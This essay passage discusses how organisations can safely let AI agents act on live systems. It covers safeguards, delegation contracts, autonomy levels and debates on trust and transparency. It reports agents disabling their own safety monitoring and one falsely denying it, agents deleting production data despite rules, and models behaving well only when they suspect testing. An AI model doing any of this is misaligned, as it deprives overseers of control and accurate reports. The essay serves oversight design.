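The agent's instructions described a research task, but the task became an operation because the agent could act on outside systems. An organisation should therefore classify a task by the systems the agent can act on as well as by its instructions.

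An organisation can't count monitoring as a safeguard if the agent's own account can change it. In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One of them falsely told its user that it hadn't weakened them. OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

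### Safeguards that reduce how much a person has to see

A simple formula shows why the safeguards in the upper rows of the table can replace some transparency. Let *p* be the chance that, in a given run, an agent attempts a harmful action that its permissions allow. Let *d* be the chance that somebody stops the action in time, and *L* the cost if nobody does. Then

expected loss per run = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

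Watching the agent raises *d*. Narrow permissions lower *p*, because they allow fewer harmful actions, and backups and limits lower *L*. Suppose an agent would delete a live database in one run out of 200, and losing it for good would mean losing 2,000 hours of work. With no supervision, the expected loss is 10 hours a run. If a backup cuts the loss from a deletion to 40 hours, the expected loss falls to 0.2 hours a run. People would have to stop 98% of the deletions to get the same result from supervision alone. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

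But the backup has to work. If one restoration in ten fails, the expected loss is 1.18 hours instead of 0.2, so testing a restoration before the run is worthwhile. The backup should also be in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't find. Crane complained that deleting a volume on Railway also deleted the backups he could see.

Credentials are also the weak point of permissions. The engineer may give the agent an account that can read the old database and write to the new one, but the agent can also use every other password and token on the machine where it runs. The engineer should start the agent in a clean environment that holds only the credentials for this task. Setting tokens to expire when the task should be finished limits what a forgotten copy can be used for later.

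If the agent first rehearses on a copy, its mistakes there will do little harm. For the migration, the engineer can restore a recent backup to a spare server, let the agent do the whole job there, and compare every field. The copy must be separate from the live system. Aquino reports that in the PocketOS case, the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. A rehearsal also won't reproduce everything that happens on the live system, such as customers changing their details while the agent is copying.

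Limits on speed and spending cap the damage an agent can do. If the shop's mailing system sends at most 1,000 newsletters an hour and the first complaints lead someone to stop it within three hours, no more than 3,000 people receive one by mistake. Without the limit, two million people could. A spending limit should apply to the total as well as to single payments, since an agent that can't make one large payment may split it into smaller ones.

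Staged release applies a change to a few customers first. Suppose a fault affects 200 of the retailer's two million customers. If the engineer moves a random 1% of customers to the new system, there is an 86% chance that the group contains at least one affected customer, and on average it contains two. Somebody still has to notice the fault, so each stage needs automatic checks and enough time for complaints to arrive.

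Human approval is best kept for steps that remain irreversible even with these measures, because people who face constant prompts stop reading them. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Delaying a deletion is often better still, because it gives people time to notice that they approved a mistake.

None of these measures shows that the work is right. A backup protects the retailer from a deleted database, but it is little use against a wrong consent field that nobody notices for three months. By then the newsletters have gone out, and restoring the old data would erase three months of orders. Catching silent errors therefore still requires checking the content and seeing the rules the agent applied.

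### How many organisations let agents change live systems?

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that companies became more cautious during the summer of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%, with 32% already allowing it for low-risk agents or changes and 24% preparing to. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

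These figures are weak evidence of a trend. The two surveys questioned separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. About 118 of August's 140 respondents came from organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. A larger share of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, compared with 44% in July), although the headline figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Because the headline figure combines practice with plans, it could fall without any company withdrawing a permission.

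Among organisations that test agents before release, 61% reported that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure counts organisations, so one with a single failure in a thousand releases counts the same as one with fifty, and we can't read it as a failure rate. Still, it suggests that passing a test should lead to a limited release that the company can reverse.

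### The delegation contract

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that organisations write down what each agent may do in each workflow. He calls this internal record a delegation contract, though it has no legal force. He argues that an agent's skill at one step is poor evidence of its skill at the next, while software tends to put both steps on the same screen. An agent that drafts replies to customers needs only one more click to send them, and a company can grant that power without anyone deciding to. He therefore separates capability, which tests can establish, from authority, which a named manager has to grant.

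The contract sets one of three levels of autonomy. His example is an agent that answers questions about bills.

| Level | What the agent may do | In billing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | Draft or recommend, while a person acts | Drafts a reply about an invoice, which an employee sends |
| 2. Conditional Automation | Act only when set checks pass | Sends a standard reply if the invoice matches the accounts and no warning sign is present |
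| 3. Delegated Execution | Complete a class of routine actions without prior approval, within limits and under monitoring | Sends the reply and closes the case, but can't waive a charge |

Evidence requirements define what must be on record before the agent acts. At level 2, the billing agent needs the invoice, the account status, a successful match with the accounts and the current version of the approved policy text. Escalation triggers, which return a case to a person, include contradictory records, signs of fraud or financial hardship, repeated complaints and low confidence.

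The contract also specifies who can suspend the agent's authority and on what grounds, such as unsupported statements to customers or a change in how often employees overrule it. Holmström would require recertification, meaning a new approval of the arrangement, after an incident or any change to the model, instructions, data sources or company policy. He would not ask for a contract for casual use such as brainstorming. He considers one necessary but insufficient for irreversible financial or legal actions.

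The proposal is a sensible way to organise decisions that companies otherwise make by accident, but Holmström offers no evidence that companies with such contracts have fewer failures, and he leaves each company to set the thresholds. Low confidence is an unreliable trigger because many agents report high confidence in wrong answers, so the contract should rely mainly on events that software can detect. A written prohibition does not restrain an agent, as PocketOS's rules and Lemkin's eleven warnings showed, so the contract should also name the permission or program that blocks each forbidden action.

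OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests, monitoring of whole runs and more control for users. The earlier tests were grounds for a trial, but they could not justify continued access once the trial revealed those failures.

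### Levels of autonomy in the database migration

A contract for the migration should set a level for each step, because the steps differ so much in how easily the retailer can check and reverse them.

| Step | Starting level | What earns promotion | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how each field converts | 1 | Nothing during this migration | Does not apply |
| Copying records | 1, on a spare server | A full rehearsal with no unexplained difference in any field | A failed comparison, or a change to the model or either database |
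| Switching customers over | 1, for the first 1% | Two days without unexplained errors or complaints | More failed orders or logins than on the old system |
| Deleting the old database | 1 | Nothing | Does not apply |

The conversion rules stay at level 1 because a single bad rule can damage every record. The engineer approves each rule after seeing what it would do, including how many customers it would affect. There may be thirty rules, few enough to read properly.

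Once the rehearsal has gone well, copying can move to level 2. The agent writes each batch of 10,000 customers to a holding area, and separate software compares it with the original under the approved rules. The batch enters the new database only if every field matches. One check counts the customers with recorded consent before and after copying. If the agent turned blanks into "yes", as in the earlier example, that count would rise and the software would stop the first affected batch. The engineer doesn't have to read the agent's reasoning or watch it work.

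At Level 3, the agent could write directly to the new database, with the comparison afterwards. If each comparison takes a minute, this saves at most 200 minutes over the whole migration, which is hardly worth the risk. Holmström similarly warns against treating the levels as milestones of adoption.

Level 3 makes more sense for a small, reversible job that recurs, such as correcting badly formatted postcodes once the new database is in use. The retailer might promote the agent after checking 299 randomly chosen corrections and finding no errors, which supports an error rate below 1%. It could then check 20 corrections a week and return the agent to level 2 after any error. If the agent's error rate rose to 10%, it would probably be demoted within a week. An agent with an error rate of only 0.2% would also be demoted about twice a year by chance, but this does little harm if someone investigates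 the error promptly and restores the level.

Demotion should depend on how serious the event is. If a comparison fails, one batch pauses while the engineer looks for the cause. If the agent uses a credential nobody gave it, switches off a validation rule or changes the monitoring, the engineer should withdraw its account, because the retailer can no longer assume that the other limits hold. The same applies if the database's log contains writes missing from the agent's log. Software should suspend the account automatically in these cases, since PocketOS lost its data in less time than it takes to read an alert.

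Stopping must also be safe. This is easy before the switch-over, because the old database is still running the shop. Afterwards, the retailer can go back without losing orders only if it also copies each new order to the old database. The engineer should set up and test this copying before moving the first 1% of customers. Marketing e-mails need a separate hold until someone has compared the consent totals, and the first mailing should go to a small group.

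The agent never receives permission to delete the old database. The retailer might keep it for 30 days after the last customer has moved. The engineer then restores the backup to a spare server, confirms that it works, gets a colleague's approval, and deletes the old database from an account the agent has never been able to use.

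## Is a good track record enough, or must the work be open to inspection?

The retailer might let an agent correct postcodes unsupervised after 299 clean results, although nobody has followed how it decides on each correction. Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to rely on a process in this way even if no one can follow its steps. Others think people need to see how the process produced its results, or at least be able to.

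"Transparency" can mean explaining how the numbers inside a model turn an instruction into an output, which researchers can do only in part. It can also mean letting someone check what the agent did, including the commands it ran, the data it used and the sources it read. The second doesn't require the first, just as an employer can read an accountant's books without knowing anything about the accountant's brain. Philosophers developed many of their arguments about transparency for programs that classify or predict, which leave little work to inspect. Agents leave a record of their work, so several of the answers are different for them.

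### The case for reliability

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is rational to rely on experts whose work one cannot check. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have not read the studies and could not assess them. But they have good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe it. People who insisted on checking everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

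Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. A doctor who insisted on a convincing explanation would have rejected aspirin, and could still have done harm by trusting a plausible theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

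Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that researchers can be justified in believing a reliable computer simulation's results without checking its steps, which are far too numerous for anyone to check. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas one good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies this reasoning to medical AI.

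### What else supports these examples

None of these examples rests on a track record alone. Hardwig holds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. He also notes that bias and bad faith matter less among experts, because colleagues can test each other's arguments and will detect both. Doctors didn't know how aspirin worked, but they could examine the trials that tested it. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, while a supplier can change an agent overnight.

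Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman does. In Goldman's theory the process only has to be reliable, but they also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so. They name four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation: checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis: checking whether models built on different assumptions give the same result.
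- A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
- Expert knowledge of the assumptions and of the range in which results should fall.

Only the history is a track record. Verifying a program usually means examining its code, and an expert can't assess assumptions that nobody discloses.

Their example of robustness analysis is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed that people mixed evenly within each area. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second produced 5–10% more infections. The researchers could trace the difference to the assumption of even mixing because they knew how both models worked. In the clinic study, the analyst could likewise ask for a second estimate of the reminders' effect, made with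 a different method. Running the same agent again would give weaker evidence, because the second run could repeat the first run's mistake.

### Is AI held to a higher standard than people?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence of a double standard, as people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Yet judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reach their decisions.

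In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects Zerilli and colleagues' argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Their conclusion is open to doubt even if the comparison is right. If human recruiters, for example, explain their decisions too little, perhaps they should explain more. Equally opaque decision-makers can also fail in different ways.

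Suppose 100 health authorities each ask their own analyst to estimate the effect of reminders, and each analyst independently has a 5% chance of joining the tables wrongly. About five estimates will be wrong, and they may stand out against the other 95. Now suppose all 100 authorities use the same agent, which has a 5% chance of containing a fault that always produces this mistake. The expected number of wrong estimates is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong. Those wrong estimates might also agree with each other, which would look like confirmation. This is a reason to examine a widely used agent's methods more closely than any one analyst's. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

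Bonezzi and colleagues warn that it may harm society to demand more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, replies that this depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

Asking an agent for a log of its work holds it to the same standard as people, since surgeons write up their operations, accountants keep books and scientists keep their data. The charge of a double standard is stronger against demands to open the model, because nobody asks to examine a surgeon's brain.

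### What stands behind a human expert

Few patients know how many of a surgeon's operations went wrong. They rely on several other things, some of which have counterparts for AI agents.

| Ground for trust | Human expert | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Years of cases, though clients seldom see the failures | Possibly thousands of checked runs, which an update can make obsolete |
| Training and licensing | Examinations, and often a licence that a regulator can withdraw | Tests by developers and outside evaluators, but no general licence |
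| Colleagues who can check | Other specialists who understand the methods | People and other AI models, if they can see the work |
| Liability | A client can sue the expert or the employer | A client can sue the organisation that used or supplied the agent, but not the agent |
| Something to lose | Income, reputation and the right to practise | Nothing that clearly has the same effect |

An agent can be easier to assess than a person in one respect, because an organisation can run it on hundreds of old cases before giving it a live one, which no surgeon would have time for. But exams are probably less informative about agents than about people. Someone who passes a medical exam usually has many ordinary abilities that the exam didn't test, and an agent with the same score may lack some of them.

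Checks by colleagues depend most on openness. As Hardwig points out, a patient can't judge a cardiologist directly but can ask other doctors about one. Those doctors can give an informed opinion only if they have seen some of the cardiologist's work or know people who have. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes similar arrangements among scientists, who are supposed to document their research so that other experts can check it if needed.

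A patient can therefore trust a surgeon without inspecting the surgeon's work, as long as other people can inspect it and sometimes do. Likewise, the retailer's managers don't need to read the migration log, but someone competent must be able to. If a supplier keeps both the model and the log secret, customers have only the track record and perhaps someone to sue, which is less than they have with most professionals.

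### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the hospital data, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could do without intensive care, it would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that explained their low scores. The network's good record on past patients would not have revealed this problem.

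A defender of reliability can answer that the network was accurate at the task it was tested on, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different one. A proper test of the new use could expose the problem without anyone inspecting the model. That seems right, but someone first has to realise that the use is new. In this case, they only needed to know that the data recorded what happened to patients after treatment. An auditor could learn that by inspecting the work, without understanding the network's internal calculations.

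The same holds for the laboratory agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Testing the agent on more groups would probably have exposed the fault eventually, but anyone who read the calculation could have found it in the first run.

Inspection is less useful against rare disasters and unfamiliar situations, because a trace, like a track record, covers only past runs. In those cases, limiting what the agent can do protects better than inspection or a track record.

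### Who is owed reasons?

Suppose a health authority lets an agent decide which patients to bar from online booking for missing too many appointments, and 98% of its decisions are correct. That figure doesn't help a patient who was barred by mistake. The patient needs to know the rule and which appointments the agent counted, so that they can point out that the clinic cancelled one of them.

Mateescu calls this kind of challenge contestability and makes it a condition of legitimate delegation. An agent can follow its instructions consistently and still produce a result that conflicts with what its user wanted, so users need an effective way to interrupt it, revise its decisions or refuse them. The online booking example extends this need to people who never chose to use the agent.

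The patient needs the facts and the rule behind the decision, not an account of the model's inner workings. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that there are better ways to serve goals such as fairness and contestability than opening an algorithm to scrutiny. The authority needs a record showing that the agent applied the rule, because an agent could write a persuasive justification afterwards. Some tasks need no explanation. If an agent corrects the spacing in a postcode and the letter arrives, nobody is owed an account of how it did so.

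### Trust, reliance and responsibility

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust is more than reliance. On the usual reading, the difference is that only trust can be betrayed. A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it fails, but the clock has not wronged them. Scientists who trust a colleague expect accurate measurements, and also expect the colleague not to invent data or steal their ideas. Their trust is more than a prediction that the colleague will probably behave well.

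Koskinen argues that collaborative science depends on this fuller kind of trust, which scientists can place only in someone able to take responsibility. Scientists have long used instruments they don't understand, but they could trust somebody else who understood the instrument and answered for it. They can't do the same with AI, because it can't take responsibility and nobody fully understands how it reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how such systems fit into science.

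An agent can't answer for what it did, even if its log is perfect. But logs can reduce how much trust people need, as scientific records do among colleagues, and they let a person take responsibility for the result. The analyst can answer for the 18% estimate after rerunning the script and reading the list of excluded patients, even without knowing how the model chose its words. If the analyst signs the report with no way to check it, the authority has someone to blame, but the signature isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

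Some philosophers use a less demanding definition of trust, under which people can trust machines. Adopting it would settle whether "trust" is the right word, but the health authority would still need someone to be accountable for the estimate.

### Are correct results enough in research?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because they see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

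They say that after someone solved a famous problem, mathematicians used to study the new methods, discuss and simplify them, and ideally produce a textbook account that a student could follow. Mathematicians also gave students problems to develop their skills. If AI companies announce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the ideas may never spread, even if the results are true. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed.

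Gowers (2026) agrees with much of this in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers noticed that taking differences repeatedly for *n*th powers always leads to the constant 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't prove the theorem, but it made later lessons on the subject much easier to understand, and an AI's correct proof would not have taught Gowers the same thing.

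However, Gowers, who is also a Fields medallist, doesn't accept that understanding is every mathematician's main aim. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that, while others work on problems mainly to gain understanding. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of mathematician.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains a more direct defence of accepting results without understanding them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares AI to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without any expertise. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the aim but criticises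 the medallists for saying too little about universities and journals, which have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

Nguyen is right that correct results can be valuable on their own. With a sound estimate of the effect of reminders, the health authority can decide whether to pay for them, even if nobody knows why they work. But a correct estimate from one region doesn't show whether reminders will work in another, and knowing why they work would help the authority predict that. Reminders may help in another region if patients there miss appointments because they forget, but a text message won't help patients who have no transport.

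The medallists' argument is a case for human understanding, which neither kind of transparency provides. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be open to everyone without anyone understanding it. Openness makes understanding possible, but people still have to work through the proof. A research group that wants its students to learn should therefore keep some problems for them, however good the agent's record is.

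### What opening the model could add

These arguments support inspecting the work more than inspecting the model. The best reason to look inside the model is that some problems might not show in either the track record or the trace. For example, an agent that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested could look fine in both. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for such suspicion in the model's internal activity as well as in its results.

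Customers of closed models have to rely on developers and outside evaluators for such measurements. The measurements need a track record too. If a tool is supposed to detect when a model suspects it is being tested, researchers have to try the tool on cases where they already know the answer and count its misses and false alarms.

Inspecting the work raises the same problem, because an engineer checking the database migration relies on software to compare two million records. Durán and Formanek say that trust in a simulation depends on a chain of reliable processes, and admit that they can't say where the chain ends. The engineer can at least test the comparison software first, by changing ten records in a copy of the database and seeing whether it finds all ten.
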